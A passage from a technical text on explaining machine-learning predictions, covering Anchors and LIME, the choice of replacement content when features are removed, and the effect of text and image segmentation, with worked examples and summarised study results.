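**Tables.** Ribeiro and colleagues draw a row from a validation dataset and then set the columns in the rule to values that satisfy it. The remaining columns all come from one real person, whereas LIME draws each column separately. However, the values set by the rule may not fit the rest of the row. Suppose a dataset contains 50 women and 50 men, 40 of the men are husbands, and the model predicts a high income only for people recorded as both male and husbands. The rule "relationship is husband" has a precision of 1 on the 40 real husbands. If we instead take random rows and change the relationship to "husband", half of the people are women and the precision is 0.5.

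The second test shows that the model also uses the sex column, but the test uses people who don't exist in the data. It also no longer samples strictly from *D*(*z*|*A*), since that would mean drawing only from rows that satisfy the rule.

With tables, unlike words, there may be no rule that meets the precision threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the search must end because a rule matching the original input exactly is always a valid anchor, but a condition on a numerical column usually specifies a range. In the earlier example of the 33-year-old applicant, two of the nine ages in the range get a different label, so if the ages are equally likely, no rule can have a precision above 7/9 ≈ 0.78. When no rule meets the threshold, Alibi returns the best one it has found, so users should check the precision it reports.

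For images, Anchors keeps the superpixels in the rule and lays another picture over the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that the results are bizarre. The classifier Inception still gave the label "beagle" with over 90% confidence to some images that showed the dog's head under water, in the sky or on a human body, so it doesn't need legs or a plausible setting to recognise a beagle. The researchers argue in the workshop paper that such images make explanations more robust than grey or dark patches do, but warn in the 2018 paper that their image perturbations don't allow comparisons between the explanations of different images.

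An anchor can explain any yes-or-no property of a model's output, not just a classifier's label. Ribeiro and colleagues used anchors to explain why an English–Portuguese translation system chose a particular word for "this". For "This is the question we must address", the anchor for the feminine form "Esta" was "This", "is" and "question". The Portuguese word for "question" is feminine, so the system's choice followed the grammar.

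### What the theory shows for text

Lopardo and colleagues analysed an idealised version of Anchors that checks every possible rule using the rule's exact precision. They assumed the same coin-toss perturbations as in the released code, and a classifier that uses TF-IDF, which scores each word by how often it occurs in the text and how rare it is in the whole collection. In this version, an anchor never contains a word that the model doesn't use. The released code estimates precision from samples, so its anchors sometimes include such words.

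Repeating a word can make Anchors leave it out of the rule, even when the prediction depends on it. Suppose a model labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good", and a review contains "good" once and "very" *m* times. The code decides separately whether to keep each occurrence, with probability 1/2. If the rule requires only "good", the label stays positive as long as at least one "very" remains, which has probability 1 − (1/2)<sup>*m*</sup>. With four occurrences this is 0.94, so the anchor must include "very". With five it is 0.97, and "good" alone is enough.

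In 100 runs of the released code, "very" usually disappeared from the anchor once it occurred five times. A reader would then wrongly expect "good" to make other reviews positive too. LIME's default avoids this problem because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

For a linear classifier, the score of a perturbed text is a sum of many independent coin tosses, so it approximately follows a normal distribution. This gives

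prec(*A*) ≈ Φ(*μ*/*σ*)

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the score when the rule holds, and Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*. Under mild assumptions, this approximation leads Anchors to add the words with the largest positive values of *λv*, where *λ* is a word's coefficient and *v* measures its rarity. The number of times a word occurs in the text doesn't affect this order, although it does affect LIME's weights.

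Suppose a text has 20 different words, and the classifier labels it positive if its score is above zero. The score starts at −1.5. Three words add 2 each, eight add 0.5 each, and nine subtract 0.5 each. With no conditions, the precision is 0.68. Always keeping one of the three strong words raises it to 0.86, and keeping two raises it to 0.99. The anchor therefore contains two of the strong words and omits the third, even though it adds just as much to the score, so a word's absence from an anchor is poor evidence that the model doesn't use it. Any two of the three strong words would work equally well, so different runs can return different pairs.

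Lopardo and colleagues tested the predicted order on logistic regression models for three collections of reviews. They measured agreement as the number of words found in both the anchor and the prediction, divided by the number found in either. The average was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, but only 0.35 for Yelp reviews and 0.32 for film reviews. For texts where the model's probability was below 0.75, the averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59.

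The agreement is lower for confident predictions because many short rules are then precise enough. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) notes that the released code picks one of them at random. This instability differs from LIME's, and more samples won't remove it because all the rules are valid.

For neural networks, Lopardo and colleagues replaced the coefficient with the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model is to a small change in each word's score. On networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, average agreement was between 0.45 and 0.76 for all texts and between 0.68 and 0.83 for texts with a probability below 0.75. Someone with access to the network could therefore approximate many anchors without a search. These results are empirical, and the networks were simple ones that read word scores, not language models that process words in order.

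### Long rules and conflicting rules

Near a decision boundary, almost any change to the input can change the label, so the anchor needs many conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whose predicted probability of earning more than $50,000 is 57%. His anchor fixes nine of his twelve features, including "relationship is husband" and "sex is male". A reader can see from this rule that the prediction is fragile, but the rule applies to few other people and doesn't show which features matter most. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases. At the other extreme, Alibi may return an anchor with no conditions when the model gives nearly every perturbed input the same label, which often happens with very imbalanced data.

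Two anchors can also apply to the same new input and predict different labels. Ribeiro and colleagues think this is unlikely because anchors are so precise, and they recommend warning the user and perhaps raising the threshold if it happens. High precision does limit these conflicts when both rules refer to the same *D*. For example, if each rule has a precision of 0.95 and covers 20% of the inputs, it has exceptions on at most 1% of all inputs. Every input that satisfies both rules is an exception to at least one of them, so the overlap is at most 2%. But for text and images, each anchor has its own *D*, built around the input it explains, so high precision doesn't limit how often two anchors conflict on new inputs.

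### Does an anchor hold for every possible input?

A stricter test is whether any possible input satisfies the rule but gets a different label. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, applied this test to boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. They translated each model into logical formulas and used a solver to search for a counterexample. This requires access to the model's internals.

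In their introductory example, a model classifies animals. For a pit viper, Anchors returned the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The solver corrected the rule to one with six conditions: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail.

Ignatiev and colleagues then checked the anchor for every distinct row in five datasets:

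| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | Average conditions, Anchors | Average conditions, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans (lending) | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending (recidivism) | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending (compas) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Credit risk (german) | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

They also treated LIME's top features as rules and found counterexamples for between 24.0% and 94.1% of those rules. LIME did better than Anchors on every dataset except loans, but they had given LIME the number of features a correct rule would need. They didn't give Anchors this number, and it usually chose fewer features.

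These failure rates refute a common reading of anchors, that the features outside the rule don't matter at all, but they don't show that the guarantee of Anchors is false. A rule with a precision of 0.999 still fails this test if the solver finds a single exception. That exception may also be a combination of values that never occurs in reality. Marques-Silva (2023) acknowledges this objection in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, and says that results were less negative on average when researchers accounted for which inputs can occur, as in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022). He still advises against model-agnostic explanations where errors could be catastrophic.

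*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) comes closer to testing what Anchors is designed to do, because it measures precision instead of rejecting a rule for a single exception. The researchers ran Anchors on decision trees with the usual threshold of 0.95, using both perturbations drawn from the data and uniformly random ones. They concluded that in both settings the rules were neither precise nor short. This is stronger evidence against Anchors than the counterexamples, but it covers only decision trees, for which exact methods can find better rules directly.

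## What should take the place of a removed part?

Most models can't run on an incomplete input. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, and a credit model built on twelve columns needs twelve values. An explainer can delete a word from text, but in other kinds of input it has to replace whatever it removes. The model's output then reflects the replacement as well as the loss of the original.

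Covert and colleagues define removal with a function *F*(*x<sub>S</sub>*), which gives an output when only the features in the set *S* are known. *F* must equal the model's ordinary output when all features are known, and it must not depend on the values of unknown features. The black-box model determines *F* only for the full input, so the explainer's designer has to choose what *F* returns when some features are unknown.

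Two common techniques break the second condition. Blurring a photograph leaves large, smooth shapes such as mountains visible. LIME's method for tables replaces a person's age with one from a different range, so the replacement depends on the age that was supposed to be unknown. Suppose there are four equally common age ranges, and the model outputs 1 for the person's range and 0 for the others. If the age were unknown, the average output would be 0.25. LIME's replacements never come from the person's range, so they give 0. The age then appears to add 1 to the output instead of 0.75, because LIME measures the effect of changing the age rather than the effect of not knowing it.

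### What each replacement asks

Suppose a model takes a flat's floor area and its number of rooms and outputs the area per room. The data contain four equally common types of flat: 30 m² with one room, 50 m² with two, 80 m² with three and 120 m² with four. For the largest flat, the output is 30. To find out how much the number of rooms mattered, we can remove it in several ways:

| Replacement for "four rooms" | Values used | Average output | Apparent effect of having four rooms |
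|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value (the mean) | 2.5 | 48 | −18 |
| Independent draws from the data | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 62.5 | −32.5 |
| Draws conditional on the area | 4 | 30 | 0 |

A fixed value of zero would give no output at all, because the model would have to divide by it.

Covert and colleagues explain that conditional and independent draws give the same result if the features are independent of each other. If the model is also linear, replacing a feature with its mean gives that result too. They acknowledge that these two assumptions rarely hold together for the complex models people want to explain. Neither holds in the flat example. The link between area and rooms accounts for the difference between 30 and 62.5, and the division accounts for the difference between 62.5 and 48.

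The same framework covers the replacements for text and images:

| Replacement content | What it does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value or colour | puts the same value in every gap | How does this input compare with one that has that value here? |
| Mean colour of the patch | removes texture but keeps the average colour | Does the detail inside the patch matter? |
| Blur | removes fine detail but keeps large shapes | Does fine detail matter? |
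| Deletion | shortens the text | What is the output for the shorter text? |
| Unknown-word token | hides the word but keeps its place | What is the output with an unfamiliar word here? |
| Uniform draws | picks any value in the feature's range | What is the average output over all values, common or rare? |
| Independent draws | takes values from the data, whatever else is in the input | What if someone changed this value and nothing else? |
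| Conditional draws | takes values that occur together with what remains | What output would we expect without knowing this value? |
| Generated content | has a generative model fill the gap to match what remains | The same, as far as the generator has learned the data |

An explainer that draws missing values independently of the features it keeps can take them all from one row of the data, as KernelSHAP does, or draw each column separately. Separate draws could combine the latitude of one house with the longitude of another and produce a location in the sea.

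Fixed values need only one query per mask. They also add no sampling error, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) confirmed in a synthetic experiment. Both kinds of random draw, independent and conditional, added error that shrank with more samples and tended to be smaller for conditional draws. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), these two kinds of draw are by far the most common ways to remove features in practice.

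### A coloured patch can hide too little

By default, LIME removes a patch of an image by filling it with its mean colour. A patch of clear sky looks the same after this, so its weight will be near zero even if the model relies on the sky. Mean colours also leave faint edges between neighbouring patches, which can be enough to reveal an object.

In an example from Sokol and Flach, a classifier labelled a photograph "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When they covered all but one of the segments with their mean colours, the probability was still 77%. When they used black instead, it fell to 9%. A user who relied on mean colours would conclude that hiding nearly the whole picture barely affects the prediction.

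They then tested eight colouring strategies on 100 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the classifier Inception v3. Six strategies used a single colour (black, white, red, green, blue or pink), one gave each segment a random colour, and one used each segment's mean colour. They divided each image into between 5 and 40 segments and covered more and more of them, trying 20 random patterns of covered segments at each step and measuring the squared change in the probability of the original top class.

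Filling segments with their mean colour changed the probability least, and the gap from the other strategies widened as the segments shrank, since small patches are often nearly uniform already. The other seven strategies behaved similarly. Sokol and Flach conclude that explainers should avoid mean colour.

That advice is sound for images like the dog, but the experiment measures only how much the output changed. A black patch can change the output by hiding evidence or by making the picture look strange, and we can't separate the two effects from the squared change alone.

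Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested removal more directly. They cut the bird out of each of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways, and checked how often Inception v3 still named the right class:

| Filling | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
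| Background painted in by a neural network | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

The bird's outline remained visible after blurring, greying or adding noise. Agarwal and Nguyen say that blurred and greyed birds are three times as recognisable as painted-over ones, but the table supports this only for blur; the ratio for grey is 1.5. It's also unclear how often a classifier should be right once the bird is removed, because it might correctly predict a water bird from the surrounding lake. Blur is clearly the weakest option. In a separate set of 2,000 images, blurring the entire picture still left the correct class with an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among 1,000 classes.

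Changing the rule for choosing the replacement colour may not help. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight rules on a photograph labelled "band-aid", including black, the mean colour of the neighbouring patches and the median colour at the image's border. None of the LIME explanations ranked the plaster as the most important patch. The paper argues that a fixed rule fails when the new colour resembles the old one or when the patch's outline reveals what was there. The test used one image, chosen because default LIME fails on it, so it shows that such failures exist but not how common they are.

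### Inputs the model has never met

A replacement can also cause the opposite problem by changing the input too much. A classifier is trained to label real photographs, and that training doesn't determine what it should output for a photograph half covered in grey patches. The score may therefore drop because the patched image is unlike the training photographs, rather than because the patches hide evidence.

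Agarwal and Nguyen show this with a picture of a freight car. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out random patches of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. Taken at face value, those numbers mean the background matters more than the car.

They also collected 100,000 of LIME's perturbed images, 500 for each of 200 photographs, and looked at the classifier's top label for each. About 20.5% of these labels came from three of the 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a ruffled mushroom). The classifier seems to respond to the grey patches as if they were puzzle pieces.

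A LIME explanation is unreliable if the model gives nearly every perturbed image a probability near zero for the original class. The weights then depend on the few images that happened to score higher, and a new random seed produces a different heatmap.

Tables and text have the same problem. In the flat example, independent draws produce a 120 m² flat with one room, which doesn't exist in the data. The formula gives a sensible answer for such a flat, but a model trained on the four real types would have to extrapolate. "This movie is not" is also an unlikely film review. If perturbed inputs are recognisably artificial, a dishonest developer can also exploit them to manipulate the explanation.

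### Painting in a plausible background

*Inpainting* means filling a hole in a picture with content that fits the surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen built it into LIME by replacing the grey patches with the output of DeepFill, a neural network trained for this task, and left the rest of LIME unchanged. They compared their version, LIME-G, with the original on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 photographs of places.

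The improvements were consistent but modest. The error rate for locating the main object with the ImageNet heatmaps fell from 28.05% to 26.55%. A second measure tracked how quickly the classifier's confidence dropped as pixels were deleted in order of importance. LIME-G improved this score, where lower is better, from 0.136 to 0.117 on ImageNet and from 0.192 to 0.158 on Places. A third measure, which rewards small highlighted regions that the classifier still recognises, showed little difference.

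These tests don't settle whether the explanations describe the model better. If a classifier relies on the background, an accurate heatmap should miss the object. The deletion test also sets pixels to zero, so it scores explanations on the same kind of unnatural image that inpainting is meant to avoid.

Lindl and colleagues used a newer inpainting network, LaMa, in a version of LIME called LILI. They also let the hole extend a few pixels beyond the edge of each superpixel. Their comparison used Inception v3 and ImageNet photographs:

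| | LIME (mean colour) | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real images (lower is more realistic) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency score, best setting (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.74 | −1.82 |
| Agreement between repeated runs (1 is perfect) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation, without enlarged holes | 4.4 | 8.7 | 12.1 |

The first row compares the network's internal responses to real and perturbed images. On this measure, LILI does far better than plain LIME but LIME-G does worse, so inpainting doesn't guarantee realism. A good score also doesn't guarantee that anything was removed, because an inpainting network that perfectly restored the missing parts would score very well while leaving the image unchanged.

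The saliency score rewards small, recognisable regions. LILI's average advantage over LIME is 0.19, which is small compared with the variation between images. The middle half of LIME's scores spans about 1.1. The comparison used only 100 images.

Agarwal and Nguyen found LIME-G's heatmaps more consistent than LIME's across random samples, but Lindl and colleagues found its rankings less consistent. The comparisons differed in the replacement colour, the classifier, the number of samples and the measure of agreement, so it's hard to say which difference explains the disagreement. Lindl and colleagues suggest that inpainting might be less consistent because the network fills a removed patch differently depending on which other patches are missing, whereas a patch replaced with mean colour always looks the same.

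### Generating the rest of an image or sentence

Anchors needs many different perturbed images that all contain the patches named in the rule. David, Keane and Noh (2019), in *GANchors*, objected to the original method of laying those patches over an unrelated photograph, because the combination looks like nothing in the training data. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. Their method makes each perturbed image as follows:

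1. Start with random numbers and generate a picture.
2. Adjust the numbers until the picture closely matches the patches in the rule.
3. Paste the original patches over the matching areas, and keep the generated content everywhere else.

Different starting numbers lead to different pictures. To save time, they also trained a second network to suggest good starting points. They tested the method on handwritten digits, with one image of each digit, 15 patches per image and three runs for each:

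| How the rest of the image was filled | Minutes per explanation | Precision | Patches in the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another picture | 0.08 | 0.982 | 4.2 |
| GAN, random starting points | 4.46 | 0.987 | 1.87 |
| GAN, suggested starting points | 1.62 | 0.993 | 1.63 |

The rules became much shorter but took at least 20 times as long to compute. Each method measured precision on its own perturbed images, so the precision figures don't show that one set of rules is more reliable than another. In a second test, on a classifier that detects smiles, most of the anchors consisted of the mouth, the lower face or both, and all the anchors shown had a precision of 1.0.

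For text, a language model can play the same role, and Alibi offers this as an option for Anchors. In "This ___ is not bad", the model might fill the blank with "film", "book" or "one", so the classifier receives ordinary sentences instead of sentences containing "UNK".

### Changing the masks or the model instead

One can also keep the usual replacement content but change which superpixels are removed together. LIME keeps or removes each superpixel independently, although neighbouring ones often belong to the same object. Shi, Zhang and Fan (2020), in *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation*, proposed MPS-LIME, which connects superpixels that touch. Each mask keeps one superpixel, two that touch, or three that all touch each other.

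A test on six photographs compared LIME with MPS-LIME. The probability that LIME's surrogate predicted for the original photograph differed from the classifier's by 0.08 to 0.72, and in four cases it was above 1. With MPS-LIME, the error was at most 0.015. The surrogate's *R*², the share of the variation in the outputs that it accounts for, was 0.35 to 0.74 with LIME and 0.89 to 0.99 with MPS-LIME. MPS-LIME also took about half as long to run.

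This is weak evidence that the explanation is better. The test used few photographs, and each *R*² measures the fit to a method's own perturbed images, so MPS-LIME's images may simply be easier to fit. Masks that keep at most three patches also hide nearly the whole picture, which makes the perturbed images less like the original and no more natural.

Another approach is to change the model. Covert and colleagues describe methods that hide features at random during training, so that the model learns to treat a zero as missing information. Masked inputs are then no longer off-distribution. This requires control over the training, which people explaining another organisation's model don't have. Other methods train a second model to predict the first one's outputs from incomplete inputs, but the second model's accuracy then limits the accuracy of the explanation.

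### When the replacement restores the evidence

A realistic replacement can restore what the explainer was supposed to remove. Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips in a photograph, but the mask left thin traces of them at its edges. LaMa used those traces to fill the rose hips back in, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. When the researchers enlarged the hole by eight pixels, LaMa filled it with background instead, and the confidence dropped sharply. But with a larger hole, removing one patch also removes the edges of its neighbours.

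The problem is worse when an object covers several patches. Suppose an object spans *p* superpixels, the inpainting network restores it whenever at least one of them remains, and the classifier outputs 1 if the object is visible and 0 otherwise. LIME keeps each patch with probability one half. If all the perturbed images count equally, the weight of each of these patches is

1 − [1 − (1/2)<sup>*p*−1</sup>] = (1/2)<sup>*p*−1</sup>

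The first 1 is the output when the patch is present. The term in square brackets is the average output when the patch is absent, since the object then disappears only if the other *p* − 1 patches are missing too. With five patches, each gets a weight of 0.06, even though the classifier depends entirely on the object.

Inpainting networks can also add misleading details to an image. Agarwal and Nguyen found that DeepFill worked well at replacing a bird with background, but when they kept the bird and asked for a new background, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. DeepFill had not learned that second task, but LIME's random masks often hide large parts of the background. The classifier may then respond to a beak that the inpainting network generated, and the explanation will give weight to whichever patches tend to produce it.

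David and colleagues saw that a GAN can restore the evidence removed from a handwritten digit. If the rule keeps the curves of a 2, the GAN will almost always draw a 2 around them, so the label stays the same even if the classifier relies on parts of the digit outside the rule. They concede that this weakens the explanation, because the patches in an anchor may only be correlated with the ones that matter.

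Language models can do the same with words. In "This movie is not bad, and I would see it again", a good language model will replace "bad" with a word like "boring" or "terrible", because the rest of the sentence is positive. The prediction will barely change, so "bad" will seem unimportant. Random replacement adjectives would include "good", and the lower score for "not good" would show that the choice of word matters.

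### Should the replacement depend on what remains?

Inpainting, GANs and language models approximate conditional draws, because they choose content that fits the rest of the input. Covert and colleagues use probability theory to argue for conditional draws. A classifier estimates how likely each label is given the whole input. For its outputs on partial inputs to obey the laws of probability under the real data distribution, they must be averages over the values that the missing features take when they occur with the known ones. Independent draws also follow those laws, but only for an imaginary dataset in which the missing features are unrelated to the known ones.

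Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reach the opposite conclusion. They want to know what causes the model's output, and its causes are the numbers fed into it. Changing one of these numbers doesn't change the others, however strongly the corresponding properties are linked in the world. They therefore recommend independent draws and consider it a mistake to try to improve SHAP with better conditional draws.

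Their example is a model with two yes-or-no inputs that are always equal in the data, each being 1 half of the time. The model copies the first input and ignores the second. For a case where both are 1, the average outputs are:

| Inputs kept | Conditional draws | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With conditional draws, knowing the second input reveals the first, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. With independent draws, the first has 0.5 and the second has 0, which matches how the model works. In both cases, a LIME surrogate that counts the four masks equally gives weights equal to the Shapley values.

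The opposite happens with the flat, where the model divides by the number of rooms but conditional draws give that number no importance, because the area already determines it. Conditional draws can therefore assign importance to a feature the model ignores and none to one it uses.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose the first input is a person's district and the second is their ethnicity. A developer looking for the column that drives the predictions needs independent draws, which show that the model never uses ethnicity. A regulator may care more that the predictions differ between ethnic groups, which conditional draws show. Independent draws suit LIME and Anchors better, because both methods are supposed to explain what a model does with its input. However, independent draws can produce impossible combinations, and a trained model's behaviour on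 these may reveal little about its behaviour on real ones.

The choice matters only when features are related. *iSAGE* (2023), a method for explaining models on data that arrive continuously, includes both kinds of draw, and their results barely differed when the features were independent. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) measured the difference on real tables by drawing replacement values from the 20, 50 or 200 rows most similar to the input instead of from all the data. The feature rankings changed moderately, with the largest changes for closely related pairs such as latitude and longitude. Using 200 rows brought the results closer to those of independent draws than using 20 did, as expected, because a larger group of rows has less in common with the input. In a synthetic test with correlated features, independent draws identified the right pair more accurately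 than draws from similar rows.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* keeps independent draws as the default and recommends reporting both when features are strongly correlated. We can run the same check on images and text by comparing a plain replacement with a generated one. If a patch matters when it is blacked out but not when an inpainting network fills it, either the black patch confused the classifier or the network restored the evidence. Looking at a few of the perturbed images will often show which.

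## How much does the explanation depend on how the input is divided?

LIME and Anchors can explain a prediction only in terms of the components the input is divided into, and someone has to choose where to divide it. Two people who divide an input differently can get different explanations of the same prediction, even if they use the same replacement content. The effect is easiest to see in a short text.

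### Words, phrases and sentences

LIME gives "not" a weight of 0.30 and "bad" a weight of 0.00 when they are separate components of "This movie is not bad" and all four texts count equally. If we treat "not bad" as one component, only two texts remain, with outputs of 0.9 and 0.6, so the phrase gets a weight of 0.30. We can also keep the two words separate and add a component for the pair, which is 1 only when both words are present. The surrogate then has enough weights to match all four outputs exactly. This is one way to apply Sokol and Flach's suggestion of *n*-grams.

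| Components | Weight of "not" | Weight of "bad" | Weight of "not bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.30 | 0.00 | – |
| One phrase | – | – | 0.30 |
| Two words and their pair | −0.20 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

Depending on how the input is divided, "bad" is irrelevant, part of a positive phrase, or strongly negative. Each row is the correct least-squares answer for its components. The last row is the most informative because it shows that "bad" lowers the score on its own but raises it together with "not". However, a 20-word text would need 190 extra weights, one for each pair of words, or 19 if we count only neighbouring pairs.

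The division matters even more for Anchors. The anchor was "not" and "bad" when the words were separate. If the phrase is one component, the model labels both remaining texts positive, so a rule with no conditions has a precision of 1. Anchors returns that empty rule, so the explanation does not include the phrase.

Repeated words raise a similar problem because LIME's library removes all occurrences of a word together by default. Removing "not" from "The acting is not good, but the plot is not bad" reverses both judgements. If the two changes cancel out, "not" gets a weight near zero, although each occurrence matters a great deal. Some programs also discard stop words, which are very common words such as "the", before they choose the components. If "not" is on the list of stop words, it can't appear in the explanation.

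Sentences are practical units for long documents, including long prompts for language models. A review with 200 different words in 12 sentences has 2<sup>200</sup> possible word masks but only 4,096 sentence masks, so an explainer could try every sentence mask. Deleting whole sentences also leaves the others grammatical. But a sentence like "The acting is superb but the plot is dull" gets a single weight even though it contains two opposite opinions. One compromise is to start with sentences and then divide the most important ones into words.

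There is little evidence on this question. Sokol and Flach experimented on images and tables but not on text, because they doubted that one study could cover the many ways of preparing text.

### Superpixels based on colour

The usual superpixel algorithms group pixels by colour and position, without recognising objects. Quickshift, LIME's default, links each pixel to a nearby one in a denser region of colour and position. SLIC starts from a regular grid of centres, assigns each pixel to the most similar centre nearby, and recalculates the centres until they stop changing. Felzenszwalb's algorithm groups neighbouring pixels so that they differ less within a patch than between patches. Compact Watershed grows patches from chosen starting points until they meet, and the borders tend to fall where brightness changes sharply.

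In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) tested whether the algorithm that divides the image matters. They used LIME to explain a network that detects malaria in images of blood cells. For each of 85 images that the network had correctly classified as infected, they compared LIME's most important patch with the area that a person had marked as the sign of infection. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

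| Algorithm | Average overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact Watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Tuning Quickshift closes about four fifths of the gap between its default version and Compact Watershed, so the settings matter more than the choice of algorithm. Schallner and colleagues tuned the methods to maximise this overlap, which makes the high scores less surprising. The overlap also measures agreement with a person rather than with the model, so an accurate explanation would have scored badly if the network had relied on the colour of the stain around the parasite. Schallner and colleagues expect Compact Watershed to do worse on large, uneven features because it produces small patches of similar size.

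In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested over 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring formula on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. To measure an explanation's quality, they hid pixels from least to most important, then from most to least, and subtracted the classifier's average confidence in the second run from that in the first. The choice of segmentation had a significant effect on the result, whereas four formulas, including those of LIME and SHAP, all scored between 24.0% and 25.8% with several thousand random masks.

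The formula did matter with few samples. With only 50 random masks, LIME's score fell to 6.8%, while a method that averages the outputs for each patch reached 16.0%. The images had about 49 patches, so LIME's linear model had to estimate about 50 numbers from 50 outputs. A finer division would need more samples.

Pihlgren and Främling also made the boundaries less important by fading each removed patch towards its edges and giving every pixel a weighted average of the scores of the patches around it. This improved the average result considerably.

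### When the patches don't fit the picture

Superpixels suit documents poorly because the meaning of a page depends on text blocks, columns and tables rather than patches of colour. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained the decisions of a network that sorts scanned pages into categories such as invoices, budgets and forms. They compared explanations that divided the pages into superpixels, plain grids, or boxes around text found by optical character recognition (OCR).

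They ran LIME repeatedly on each page, measured how well the rankings of the components agreed, and tested the rankings in two ways. Insertion starts with a fully masked page and restores the most important components first, so a better ranking gives a higher average confidence. Deletion removes the most important components first, so a better ranking gives a lower average confidence. A random ranking would score about the same on both tests, so the difference between the two scores, shown in the last column, is a useful summary of how good a ranking is.

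| Division | Agreement between runs | Surrogate's *R*² | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| OCR boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| OCR boxes, rest of page as one component | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 | −0.18 |
| OCR boxes, rest of page in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

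Quickshift's rankings were hardly better than random, although its deletion score looks good on its own. The OCR boxes did best, but explanations based on them can't attribute anything to margins or ruled lines outside the text. The fifth row has the best-fitting surrogate and the worst ranking, so a high *R*² doesn't show that a division is good.

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the greater stability mainly to components that match the page's structure, but the number of components seems at least as important. The most stable division was a plain 4 × 4 grid, which cuts across text blocks, and adding a fine grid to the OCR boxes made them less stable than SLIC.

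The better argument for text boxes is that they exposed a fault in the classifier. Many pages in this dataset carry an identification code that reveals their category. Two other research teams had already shown that classifiers rely on these codes, and one found that accuracy drops when the codes are covered. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages, and LIME with OCR boxes ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five patches on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39.

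They selected the 15 pages because the OCR boxes had worked on them, so the comparison can't show how often SLIC found a code that the boxes missed. They suggest that SLIC merged the code with the background, diluting its effect. But removing a merged patch also removes the code, so merging alone should make the location less precise rather than lower the weight. More likely, SLIC split some codes between several patches, or sampling noise scrambled the ranking of so many components.

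### Dividing a photograph into objects

Segmentation models can outline whole objects. The best known is the Segment Anything Model (SAM) from Meta, which was trained on a very large collection of images. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, use it in a version of LIME called DSEG-LIME:

1. SAM outlines everything it can find in the picture, at several levels of detail.
2. DSEG-LIME discards segments smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, so that a car's doors come under the car.
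3. It uses the largest segments as components and adds any leftover areas to the nearest one.
4. If the user wants more detail, it divides the most important segments into their parts and runs LIME again.

They compared DSEG-LIME with four colour-based algorithms on 100 ImageNet photographs, with about 21 segments per photograph on average. They adjusted the other algorithms to produce similar numbers. The results below are for ordinary LIME with each division:

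| | SAM | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the highlighted area changes the prediction (images out of 100) | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| The highlighted area alone keeps the prediction (images out of 100) | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| Gradual deletion (lower is better) | 1.12 | 0.81 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Size of the explanation (lower is more compact) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
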